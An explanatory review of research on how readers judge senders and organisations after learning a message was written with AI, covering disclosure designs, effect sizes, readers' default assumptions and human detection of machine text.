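# How audiences revise trust and judgment after learning a message was machine-written

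## The question and how it is tested

People now write many of their messages with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recipients often assume the sender wrote the message and learn only later, if at all, that a machine did. Since the late 2010s, researchers in communication, psychology and human–computer interaction have studied how readers judge people who write this way. Part of this research is about how much readers revise an opinion they have already formed when they learn that a machine wrote the message.

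Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, built one of their test cases around a thank-you email. Participants imagined that a close friend, Alex, had broken a leg a month earlier, and that they had driven Alex to the hospital, brought food almost every day and taken over some of Alex's work. Alex then sends 230 words of gratitude, calls the reader "my rock" and promises to be there in return. After reading the email, some of the participants learned that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and had not changed a word. (ChatGPT had in fact drafted the text for the experiment, whatever the participants heard about it.)

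### What the recipient may revise

Learning that Alex's email was machine-written can affect four separate opinions. One is the reader's view of the text. Researchers call this message credibility, meaning how accurate, authentic and believable the text seems. The email's facts are still true, since the reader really did drive to the hospital, but its warm phrases may now sound generic.

The reader may also think differently of Alex. A thank-you email matters mostly as evidence of what the sender feels, and a friend who had a machine write it may seem less sincere, or lazier, or no different. These are judgments of the sender, meaning the person or organisation in whose name a message goes out, whoever or whatever wrote it. Zhu and Molnar asked for ratings of Alex on ten traits, including sincere, trustworthy, intelligent and diligent.

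Many senders, unlike a friend, write on behalf of an institution. If a charity had sent the email to a donor, the donor could have lost confidence in the charity without thinking any less of the employee who signed it. Trust in an organisation is based on a longer record than trust in one correspondent, and it affects how people receive everything else the organisation publishes.

The message may also have changed the reader's own mind. Alex's email might have made the reader happier to keep cooking, and the charity's letter might have moved the donor to give again. Ratings of the text or the sender don't show whether that change lasts once the reader knows about the AI, which is a question about persuasion.

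One of these opinions can change while another stays the same. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's hasty, typo-filled text message, which may annoy the recipient without making the friend seem any less caring. A finding that readers "trust AI-written messages less" therefore means little unless we know which of the four opinions the researchers measured.

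### Two terms

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) named the wider field in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They define AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to serve that person's goals. This covers everything from a corrected spelling to a wholly generated email, but excludes conversations with Siri, which represents no other person, and the algorithms that rank a news feed. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) reserve it for messages that a person wrote with AI assistance and put messages created wholly by AI in a separate class. A wholly generated email like Alex's would therefore count as AI-mediated under the first definition but not the second.

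Ghostwriting means composing a message that another person sends as their own. Human ghostwriters have long done this for politicians and celebrities, usually under a contract that keeps their part secret, and a chatbot can do it for anyone. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which users did not consider AI-generated text their own writing but refrained from publicly declaring that an AI had written it. This is one reason recipients often find out late or never.

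### Four designs under one name

A disclosure is any statement to the audience that AI had a part in writing a message. It is up front if it comes before or with the message, and late if it comes after readers have read it. A late disclosure by someone other than the sender, such as a journalist or a colleague, is an exposure. Researchers have used "disclosure" for experiments that differ a good deal in what readers learn and when.

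| Design | What the reader goes through | Is there a rating from before the news? | Does the reader learn that the sender hid the AI's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Message and label together, then rating | No | No |
| Told before rating | Message, then the news, then rating | No | No |
| Before and after | Message, rating, the news, the same rating again | Yes | No |
| Exposed concealment | Message, then news of the AI and of the hiding, then rating of the sender | No | Yes |

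Khadpe and colleagues asked participants to imagine planning neighbourhood events with a friend named John. After one event drew harsh criticism, John sent a short message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Some participants saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" beneath the message, and others saw the message alone. Since nothing else differed, any gap between the two groups comes from the label. This is the right design for predicting the effect of a platform's AI badge or a line at the foot of an email. But it cannot measure how people change their minds, because the participants who saw the label never formed an opinion without it.

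A label can also affect only the readers who notice it. In the nutrition experiment in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, participants often overlooked the source information. When a label experiment finds no effect, readers may not have minded the AI or may not have seen the label. In news research, a byline naming an AI as the author changes more than a note that a human author had AI help. The systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* covered ten studies with disclosure cues and found that many also varied the apparent author, so few isolated the effect of disclosure.

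Alex's email belongs to the design in which readers learn of the AI after reading but before giving any rating. They read the text without a label, which is closer to what happens in life, so the news can affect only their later judgment. Zhu and Molnar divided 647 American participants among four conditions. One group was told that Alex had used a chatbot for everything, another that Alex had written every word, and a third that it could be either. The fourth was told nothing and went straight to the ratings. In an article on the University of Michigan's website, Molnar uses the term "AI disclosure penalty" for the fall in ratings when readers know that AI wrote the message. The term is convenient for any study that leaves the text unchanged.

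Readers did not record their opinion of Alex before they were told how the email was written. The researcher infers a change of opinion by comparing groups, assuming that the informed readers would have answered like the uninformed ones if they had not been told. Random assignment makes that a fair assumption about averages, but not about any one person. The comparison also has a small flaw, because the three informed groups read a paragraph explaining what chatbots can do before they rated Alex, while the uninformed group read it afterwards. The group told that Alex wrote the email is therefore the cleaner baseline for the group told that a chatbot did.

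Measuring revision directly requires asking the same readers the same questions before and after disclosure. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese participants read four texts each, from a set of 18 that included a gratitude letter, an apology and a news report. Participants rated the fictitious author of each text. The researchers then told them that some percentage of it, from 0 to 100, "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted the supposedly AI-written or AI-edited sentences, and asked the same questions again. All the texts were AI-generated, so the percentages were invented. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one gives each reader's shift.

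Measuring the change this directly makes the study's purpose easy to guess, because participants rate an author, read that AI wrote 70% of the text, and then get the same questionnaire again. Some may lower their ratings because a change seems expected, and others may repeat their earlier answers to look consistent. The condition with 0% AI offers a partial check, since it shows how far ratings drift when people simply answer again. But "0%" is also new information, and some participants thought better of the author after reading it.

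Participants in these last two designs never learned whether the sender had tried to hide anything. The survey, not a person in the story, revealed the use of AI, so Alex might have been willing to admit to the chatbot if asked. In real life, exposure usually comes with an accusation. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) included one in its experiment. It showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health authority. After all four posts, one group read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been making such posts with generative AI and had decided not to say so. Other groups saw an up-front AI label, a statement that no AI was involved, or no mention of AI at all. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) made a similar comparison with news stories and 997 participants.

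Only this last design involves concealment, and it combines it with other factors. Participants learned all at once that AI had written the posts, that the CDC had not disclosed this, and that journalists had found out. Comparing them with the group that saw an up-front label separates the combined effect of concealment, timing and press exposure from the effect of AI use itself, but does not show how much each contributed. That would require another group that learned late but without any concealment, for example from a CDC notice explaining that the label had been left off by mistake.

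The order of the questions also limits the CDC study. Participants rated each post as they went along, so the exposed group had rated all the posts before they got the news, and they rated the CDC only afterwards. The study can therefore compare the exposed group's trust in the CDC with other groups' trust, but it has no earlier CDC rating from the same people and cannot show how exposure affected their view of the posts. A design with ratings before and after a concealment is exposed would most closely match the situation of Alex's friend, but neither Nakano and colleagues nor Long and colleagues used one.

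### Rating scales and the size of a difference

Researchers record nearly all of these opinions on a seven-point scale. The participant sees a trait such as "sincere" and picks a value from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), or from −3 to +3 in the study by Nakano and colleagues. Researchers ask about several related traits and combine the answers, because mood or the wording of a question can easily distort a single answer. The range of the resulting score depends on how they combine the answers. Nakano and colleagues add them, so a trustworthiness score built from six statements runs from −18 to +18, and a drop of 6 is an average of one point per statement. Long and colleagues average them, so their scores stay between 1 and 7.

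Points on different scales do not compare well, because some questions draw nearly the same answer from everybody and others divide people. The standardised difference, written *d*, corrects for this:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the distance of a typical answer from the average. In the CDC study, the posts scored 6.12 on message credibility, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and the CDC scored 5.51 on trustworthiness, with a standard deviation of 1.43. A fall of half a point would be a *d* of about 0.60 for the posts and 0.35 for the CDC. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. Because the scale stops at 7, a message that already averages 6.12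 can lose far more credibility than it can gain.

Some studies standardise their ratings. Zhu and Molnar subtracted each scenario's average from its ratings and divided by the standard deviation, so a score of zero is an average rating for that email and a negative score is below average. Their group averages are therefore not points on the seven-point scale. The gap between two of these averages also does not equal *d*, because *d* divides by the spread within the groups rather than the spread of the whole sample.

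Finally, it matters whether a study compares different people or the same people twice. Some people give high marks to everyone, so a comparison between groups needs many people to detect a shift despite that variation. Zhu and Molnar calculated that they needed 164 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.40. Comparing each reader's answer with their own earlier one cancels out the habit of marking high or low. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 35 people in all are enough to detect the same shift. The *d* can also mean something different, because researchers who study the same people twice often divide the shift by the standard deviation of the changes, which is smaller when people's answers are stable. With a correlation of 0.8, a shift of 0.40 between groups becomes 0.63, even though opinions have moved no further. Nakano and colleagues avoid this confusion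 by reporting shifts in points, but their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Zhu and Molnar.

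## What readers assume before anyone tells them

How far readers' opinion of a sender falls when they learn about the AI depends partly on how high it was before. Readers who half-suspect that every polished email was written by a chatbot will already have marked the sender down a little, so their opinion has less room to fall. Readers who never think of AI give the sender full credit for writing the message, and can withdraw all of it. The experiment with Alex's thank-you email is the best evidence on which kind of reader is more common.

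### The first experiment

Zhu and Molnar used four messages, including the thank-you email. Other participants imagined reading an application from a would-be nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. Each participant read one message, and all the messages came from Alex and were about the same length. The survey was titled "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication", and its instructions didn't mention AI because the researchers wanted to see whether participants would think of it unprompted.

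Participants described their first impression in their own words, then rated Alex's traits. The table gives the average rating for each of the four groups in standardised units, where zero is average.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the message | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either Alex or a chatbot | 0.13 |
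| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The second and last rows differ by a *d* of 1.69, about twice what psychologists call a large difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average participant who knew that Alex wrote the message thought better of Alex than about 95% of those who knew that a chatbot wrote it.

The first row is more relevant to what readers assume. Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the message rated Alex about the same as participants who knew that Alex had written every word (*d* = 0.07, well within chance). The two groups also described Alex similarly. Zhu and Molnar subtracted the number of negative words in the descriptions from the number of positive words. The net score was 0.114 for the uninformed group, 0.110 for the group that knew a human wrote the message, and 0.029 for the group that knew about the chatbot, whose members used words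 like "lazy" and "insincere".

Nobody asked the uninformed participants who they thought had written the message, so their belief in a human author is an inference from their ratings. They could have suspected a chatbot and not minded, but participants from the same pool minded a great deal when they knew, so widespread suspicion should have lowered the uninformed group's ratings.

### From ratings to a probability

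The group that read "it could be either" allows a rough estimate of how likely people think AI is once the idea is in front of them. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of two others, the impression they would have of a human writer and the one they would have of a chatbot user. The weights are the probabilities the reader gives to each:

*I*(uncertain) = *p*(human) × *I*(human) + *p*(AI) × *I*(AI)

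Since the two probabilities add up to 1, *p*(human) is 1 − *p*(AI), and the equation can be solved for the one unknown:

*p*(AI) = [*I*(uncertain) − *I*(human)] ÷ [*I*(AI) − *I*(human)]

The averages from the table give (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39), or a little over 19%. Participants therefore rated Alex as if human authorship were about four times as likely as AI authorship. The figure was 18% for the thank-you email, 24% for the nanny application, 14% for the cover letter and 20% for the feedback. The net word scores give a lower figure, 13.6%.

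The instructions had presented the two possibilities without hinting that one was likelier. A participant who thought they were equally likely would have rated Alex at about −0.28, far below the actual rating of 0.13.

The same calculation for the uninformed participants gives a value just below zero. Even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, where their impression is 0.08 below that of the group with a human writer, the result is only about 6%. So raising the possibility of AI lowered people's opinion of Alex (*d* = 0.51 between the uninformed and uncertain groups), although neither group knew what Alex had done.

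The 19% may not be how likely readers thought AI use was, though. The formula assumes that people weight the two impressions by how likely they think each one is, and Zhu and Molnar point out that they may not. Wrongly accusing a friend of faking gratitude is a worse mistake than naively believing it, so a reader who thinks AI use is quite likely may still give Alex the benefit of the doubt. In that case, 19% is the weight readers gave their suspicion in the ratings, and they could privately be more suspicious than that.

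Zhu and Molnar compare this with what the participants said about themselves. In the previous two weeks, 46% had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. On average, they guessed that only 42% of Americans had *ever* done so, and only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. They seem to underestimate how common the practice is, especially among people they know. However, the sample came from an online panel with an average age of 37.5, and younger participants used chatbots more, so the sample may use them more than Americans overall.

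The 46% and 19% figures are harder to compare directly because the first is a share of people and the second is the probability for a single message. Someone who polished one email with a chatbot and wrote a hundred others alone still counts towards the 46%. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 of the fourteen days, and only 1.2% had used it every day. When Zhu and Molnar collected these answers in November 2024, 19% may have been a fair estimate of the chance that an ordinary email involved AI, or even a high estimate of the chance that a chatbot wrote the whole email. The uninformed group's estimate of roughly zero is stronger evidence of naivety, because it was too low on any reading of the usage data.

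### Familiarity with AI does not produce suspicion

Zhu and Molnar got matching results when they ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new American participants. They were testing the obvious explanation for the first results, that people did not yet know what chatbots could do. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes the version of the study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The new messages included a social media post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile.

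This time the researchers also asked how much time and mental effort the sender had put in. Participants who knew nothing about the AI credited the sender with as much mental effort as those who knew a human had written the text. This is closer to a direct measure of the default, since crediting someone with the effort of writing means believing that they wrote. (Why the missing effort then costs the sender so much is a separate question.)

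Heavy users of generative AI, defined in Molnar's article for the University of Michigan as people who use it at least every other day, were no more suspicious than anyone else. They penalised the sender slightly less than people who rarely or never use AI when they knew about its use, but formed the same favourable impression as everyone else when they didn't know. In the first experiment, participants' self-rated expertise with AI was not significantly related to how they judged Alex. So people who generate messages themselves apparently don't conclude that the messages they receive may be generated as well.

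Zhu and Molnar also consider wishful thinking as an explanation, since it would be unpleasant to believe that one's friends send machine-written thanks. Participants did guess that people close to them use AI less than Americans in general, but the probabilities by scenario don't fit this explanation well. Participants put the probability of AI use at 18% for the friend's email, 20% for the colleague's feedback, 24% for one stranger's message and only 14% for the other, a cover letter. The groups were small, so these differences may be noise.

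Outside such experiments, some readers do suspect AI unprompted. In *Most People Don't Realize* (Katie Couric Media), Molnar gives academia as the clear example of a setting where people may already be hypervigilant, and adds that employers have begun to discount cover letters. The low figure for the cover letter does not contradict this, since the participants were ordinary people imagining one application, not recruiters who have read hundreds. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) documents Amazon customers who accuse books on AI and machine learning of being machine-written, though readers of those books are more likely than most to know what chatbot prose looks like. Their reviews also don't show how many other readers never considered whether the book was machine-written.

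Molnar has said that the next experiments will look for what triggers suspicion, such as high stakes in grading or hiring, or a reader's own bad experience. So far, the default assumption is best established for personal and routine professional messages that AI wrote entirely and Americans read in a survey with nothing at stake.

### Whether the text gives the machine away

Readers who start out trusting a text could still change their minds partway through if machine prose looked different enough. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether it does in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, a study that predates ChatGPT. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by real users and some by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly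 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 51.6% when participants were paid for right answers and 51.2% when they were told after each judgment whether they had been right.

Participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict, and they shared the same mistaken rules. A profile that mentioned family or used "I" seemed human to them, although neither feature was more common in the human profiles. They were 5% more likely to attribute a profile with grammatical errors to a machine, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. Jakesch and colleagues also had a separate group mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on those marks identified the AI profiles with 58.8% accuracy, so readers could notice some signs of machine writing but misread others. When the researchers selected AI profiles to suit the mistaken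 rules, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

Newer tests, with newer models, give a similar picture for ordinary readers:

- *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human and AI texts (*d* = 0.04). This held for each of the six models, including some small enough for anyone to download and run.
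- In Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time. They leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two automated detectors reached 88% on the same texts.
- Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, asked 390 Japanese adults to judge comments on public policy. Accuracy stayed near chance even among those with the best strategy, and how often people used AI made little difference. The test had only one human text beside seven AI ones, and it counted "can't tell" as a wrong answer.

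Professional experience with a kind of text helps readers only a little to tell whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which university lecturers in Germany correctly recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones.

Readers have done better in some tests. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, they identified the source of answers about eye disease 83% of the time. They mistook 48 of the 160 chatbot answers for a specialist's, but only 6 of the 160 specialists' answers for a chatbot's. This is the pattern we would expect if readers assumed a human author by default, even when they knew that some of the answers were AI.

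The most serious counter-evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). They hired five people who often used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, and showed them 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. They relied on overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Paraphrasing the articles did not hide these signs. Four other people, who did not write with AI, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly labeled more than half of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

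Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge in their first batch, then recruited four more with a similar background. These five are a small, selected group, and one of them missed every article that a stronger model had written with instructions to sound human. Still, the result shows that some people can identify machine-written articles very well without any training.

Zhu and Molnar's heavy users suspected nothing, but they had a different task from Russell's readers. Russell's readers were paid two dollars an article to label each one as human-written or AI-generated and explain the choice in a paragraph. Zhu and Molnar's participants read an email in order to form an opinion of Alex. A reader who can recognise machine prose may still not look for it in a friend's thank-you note. Heavy use in Zhu and Molnar's sample also meant any use every other day, which gives far less experience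 with AI text than editing AI drafts for a living.

This difference also limits what detection tests can tell us about everyday reading, because asking who wrote a message removes the default assumption that a person did. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to judge who had written each profile, the participants answered "human" for only about half, which is far more suspicion than the uninformed readers of Alex's emails showed. Accuracy near 50% means that people who do become suspicious have little evidence to judge by, but it does not measure how often they become suspicious.

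Real messages are often harder to judge than test items, because a person may have written the first draft and a chatbot the second. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* (2025) asked raters to judge specialist texts on five degrees of AI involvement, and they were right 19% of the time. They mistook 17 of 30 wholly AI-generated texts for a mixture of human and AI writing.

### Why an unsuspecting reader has further to fall

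Zhu and Molnar's equation also gives the size of the fall. Take a reader who puts the probability of AI at *p* and then learns that a chatbot wrote everything. The reader's impression moves from the weighted average to the AI value, and the difference simplifies to:

fall = (1 − *p*) × [*I*(human) − *I*(AI)]

The bracket is 1.33 in the first experiment. The fall is the full 1.33 for a reader who never considered AI (*p* = 0) and 1.07 for one who thought AI 19% likely, and it would be 0.72 for one who thought it 46% likely. The group averages agree with the first two figures. The uninformed group was 1.37 above the group that knew about the chatbot, and the uncertain group was 1.07 above it.

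No participant went through this change, because each was in only one group. The equation also assumes that readers' final judgments don't depend on what they believed before. A reader who has warmly thanked Alex for the email might end up with a lower opinion of him than one who learns about the chatbot at once, especially if Alex seems to have hidden it.

Readers' default assumption that a person wrote a message also affects senders who write their own. Saying "I wrote this myself" gains them nothing with unsuspecting readers, who already believe it. Once readers know a message could be human- or machine-written, a human writer loses 0.26 on average for something they did not do, and can offer only their word to recover it. If discovering AI in one message makes people warier of the next, their judgments will drop less when they learn the truth, but some of that wariness will fall on honest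 writers.

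## How opinion of the sender shifts after disclosure

Nakano and colleagues had Japanese readers rate each text's author before and after learning how much of the text AI had supposedly written. On average, ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell, and they fell further as the stated share of AI grew. The drops in trustworthiness, caring and likability were largest for personal letters.

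### The experiment

Nakano and colleagues used 18 texts, three for each of six kinds of writing taken from a model for teaching and assessing writing. The texts set out to convince (a campaign speech, for example), interact with someone (a gratitude letter), reflect (a diary entry), describe (an encyclopedia entry), explore a question (a report on a new policy) or imagine (a passage from a novel). Each was about 20 sentences long. The announced share of AI ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, or about two sentences. Five readers evaluated each of the 198 combinations of text and AI share, for a total of 990 evaluations.

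GPT-4o generated all the texts, and one of the researchers corrected the Japanese translations. The percentages were invented, so an author at 0% had the same text as an author at 100%, and the percentage each reader saw was random. Differences in readers' opinions between the percentages can only come from what they believed.

### Turning the coefficients into points

Nakano and colleagues use a regression to predict each reader's shift based on the announced AI percentage, the kind of writing and the reader's knowledge of AI. For trustworthiness, the intercept is −4.676, which is the predicted shift for a descriptive text when all the other predictors are zero. The coefficient for the AI percentage is −3.236.

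These figures would be very strange if zero meant 0% AI and one meant 100%. Readers who learned that a human wrote everything would lower the author's trust score by 4.7 points, and 100% AI would lower it by only another 3.2. But many readers in the 0% condition praised the author.

The figures make sense if the percentage was standardised, so that zero stands for the average percentage, 50%, and one unit stands for one standard deviation. Eleven evenly spaced values from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 31.6, which gives:

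shift in trust = −4.676 − 3.236 × (percentage − 50) ÷ 31.6

If the coefficient of 3.2 is per standard deviation, the model predicts a trust shift of +0.4 at 0% and −9.8 at 100%. The model's published fit supports this reading. The predictors together account for about 22% of the variation in trust shifts. A coefficient of 3.2 per standard deviation would produce almost exactly that figure, while 3.2 for the whole range from 0% to 100% would produce only about 5%.

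Dividing these summed scores by the number of statements (seven for likability, six for the other measures) gives points on the seven-point scale. The table shows predictions for a reader with average knowledge of AI.

| Average shift per statement | Descriptive, 0% AI | Descriptive, 50% | Descriptive, 100% | Interpersonal, 0% AI | Interpersonal, 50% | Interpersonal, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
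| Trustworthiness | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Caring | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Competence | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Likability | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

Trust in the author falls by about 1.7 points per statement between 0% and 100% AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 1.9. A fall of two points would take an author from "quite trustworthy" to the middle of the scale. Readers' interest in future contact with the author also fell, by about 1.4 points per statement at 100% AI, and the kind of writing made no detectable difference on this question.

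### Personal letters and other writing

The interpersonal texts were a gratitude letter, an email to a friend after a long silence and an encouraging letter to a friend in hospital. Senders of these texts lost about a third of a point more in trust and half a point more in caring and likability than senders of descriptive texts.

The extra loss is about the same at every percentage, so the fall does not get much steeper as more of a letter turns out to be machine-written, and even a little AI puts the letter's author at a disadvantage. The straight line also predicts a small loss of trust at 0%, which is hard to believe because those readers had learned that a human wrote every word. Perhaps the first few marked sentences cause much of the loss, and a straight line can't fit such an early drop.

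Perceived competence shows the opposite pattern. At 100% AI use, it fell by 0.8 points for interpersonal writing, such as letters, and by 1.1 points for descriptive texts, such as encyclopedia entries. The paper's summary table gives the coefficient for interpersonal writing a minus sign, which would mean that letter writers lose more competence. But the confidence interval in the appendix runs from 0.86 to 2.85, which only fits a positive coefficient. Nakano and colleagues also write in their discussion that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in interpersonal writing, though "boosted" is too strong because competence still fell. The smaller loss is plausible, since few people read a thank-you letter to judge the writer's skill.

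In the other kinds of writing, ratings of the author mostly fell as much as they did for descriptive texts, or a little less. Perceived competence fell about a quarter of a point less for persuasive and imaginative texts than for descriptive ones. In fiction and poetry, perceived caring fell only about half as fast as the AI share grew.

### The readers' own reasons

After the second rating, readers explained in their own words why their answers had or had not changed. Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 explanations into nine themes, with GPT-5 making the first sorting and two of the researchers checking it. Five themes, with 532 comments, explain a worse opinion:

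- Doubts about the author's credibility or expertise (144 comments)
- A mechanical or unnatural style (132)
- Too little effort or too much dependence on AI (103)
- A situation in which people should not use AI (82)
- Lost warmth or sincerity (71)

Interpersonal and descriptive texts drew similar numbers of negative comments, 89 and 83, but for different reasons. Of the comments on interpersonal texts, 51 were about lost sincerity or an unsuitable occasion, and only seven were about expertise. Of those on descriptive texts, 39 were about expertise, and readers worried that the author had not checked what the AI wrote. This matches the ratings, where letter writers lost more likability and less competence than writers of descriptive texts.

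The comments about style are the most surprising, because readers had already rated the author after reading the same words. One reader of a persuasive text wrote that it "felt more mechanical" after the disclosure. Learning about the AI may have changed how readers remembered the text sounding. Or they may have noticed some stiffness at first and attributed it to the author's style until the disclosure gave them another explanation. The texts were translated from English, so some of the stiffness could have been real.

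The remaining 397 comments were neutral or positive. In 183 of them, readers felt the AI had only assisted, and two thirds of these came from readers who had seen an AI share below 50%. Others thought the AI had made the text clearer (87) or were impressed by it (69). The last 58 came from the 0% condition, where some readers thought better of authors who had done all the work themselves.

Of the 103 comments about laziness, 77 came from conditions in which at least 50% of the sentences were machine-written. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a percentage of sentences is a crude measure of effort. Two sentences that state the main argument matter more than two that fix a date, and readers could not see who had supplied the ideas.

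### Readers who know more about AI

Participants also rated their own AI literacy on three scales: using AI to solve problems, recognising when AI is involved, and resisting its influence on their decisions. Readers with higher scores lowered their opinion less. After learning that AI wrote all of a descriptive text, the average reader lowers the author's likability by 1.4 points per statement, while a reader one standard deviation above average at recognising AI lowers it by 1.1.

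When a letter is fully AI-written, the average reader's opinion of the sender falls by 2.0 and the AI-literate reader's by 1.7. The AI-literate reader of a letter still reacts more strongly than the average reader of an encyclopedia entry. Nakano and colleagues also conclude that knowledge of AI softens the reaction but does not remove the expectation that people write their own letters.

It is less clear which kind of literacy matters for trust. In their main text, Nakano and colleagues attribute the effect to recognising AI, but in the appendix they attribute it to using AI. The scales are also self-assessed, with statements such as "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'". Most people do poorly when researchers test this ability, so a high score may reflect confidence, or a liking for AI, as much as knowledge. The 69 admiring comments came from readers who scored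 well above average on all three scales, which fits either explanation. The study therefore can't show that teaching people about AI would make them more forgiving.

Experience with AI matters little in other samples. Zhu and Molnar's heavy users, for example, were only slightly more lenient than other people. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, found the same penalty after adjusting for participants' experience with AI. Differences in experience therefore don't account for the penalty, but the adjustment doesn't test whether experienced people penalise senders less.

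### Did the second questionnaire invite the change?

Some of the shift may come from readers who guessed that the researchers expected a lower score the second time. The graded results don't rule this out, because participants trying to meet that expectation would also lower their scores more for 80% than for 20%.

The recruitment notice described the study as a survey about the quality of written messages, but the researchers revealed its purpose after the first rating, and three people then withdrew. Each participant rated four texts in all, so most of the ratings made before disclosure came from people who already expected to hear about AI. Participants may have given the writers of later texts less credit from the start, which would make the measured fall too small, or they may have learned to lower their ratings after each disclosure, which would make it too large.

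The predicted shifts at 0% AI are all within about 0.3 points of zero, so answering a second time did not by itself lower ratings much. However, learning that the author had used no AI may have raised ratings enough to hide a small downward drift.

An experiment by Sahebi and colleagues is a better check because participants rated the sender only once, after disclosure. The 547 participants read a work email or a social media post supporting remote work by someone called JT. They then learned that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or had left the writing entirely to the tool. They rated him on seven-point scales for traits such as honesty and reliability. The email's sender scored 5.53 for trustworthiness as sole author and 4.11 when AI had done all the writing, and the scores for the social media post were 5.59 and 4.15.

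That is a fall of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 between the 0% and 100% conditions in the Japanese study. The samples, languages and texts all differ, so the 0.3 gap does not measure how much the repeated questions add. Still, a similar fall appears when participants have no earlier answer to revise, so the second questionnaire probably did not produce most of the effect.

Participants largely agreed in their ratings when JT had written the email (standard deviation 1.00) but disagreed more when AI had written it (1.56). Some explicitly said that JT could believe in remote work even if AI wrote the email. The average fall of 1.4 points therefore includes people who barely reacted and people who reacted very strongly.

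### Apologies

Nakano and colleagues included an apology letter, but they grouped it under "convince" with a campaign speech and a persuasive comment on a news article. The group's results therefore don't show the effect of AI use on apologies alone. If anything, they make AI look more acceptable in apologies than it probably is. Of the 82 comments that AI was out of place, 25 were about persuasive texts, 29 about interpersonal texts and four about descriptive texts. One participant doubted the sincerity of the apology after learning that AI had contributed just 10% of it.

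Experiments on apologies began before ChatGPT. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies about a conflict between colleagues, in which the person at fault used AI-based communication tools to write the apology. Participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Admitting to using the tools didn't help. But when the person apologising used only one of the three available tools, neither effect appeared. According to Zhu and Molnar, this limited use meant translation or grammar correction, which still lets the person apologising choose what to say.

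Newer tests with language models also find a large drop in opinion of the sender. When Khadpe and colleagues put the line about AI help under John's apology for the failed neighbourhood event, ratings of his warmth, a combination of traits such as kind and trustworthy, fell from 5.83 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. The standard deviations were 0.60 and 0.99, so *d* is about 1.3. For a thank-you message, warmth fell from 5.59 to 4.76, a *d* of about 0.9. These are large drops for a label that mentions only "parts" of the message, but the estimates are rough because each group had only about 35 people. Across all four kinds of message in the experiment, John's competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09, a *d* of about 0.45. As with the Japanese letters, disclosing AI help with a personal message seems to lower ratings of the sender's warmth more than ratings of their competence.

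People also judge companies more harshly for AI-written apologies. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2025) in which a fictitious company apologised for a data breach. Participants who read that the company had generated its press release with ChatGPT's help found it less sincere and less empathetic, and were less willing to forgive.

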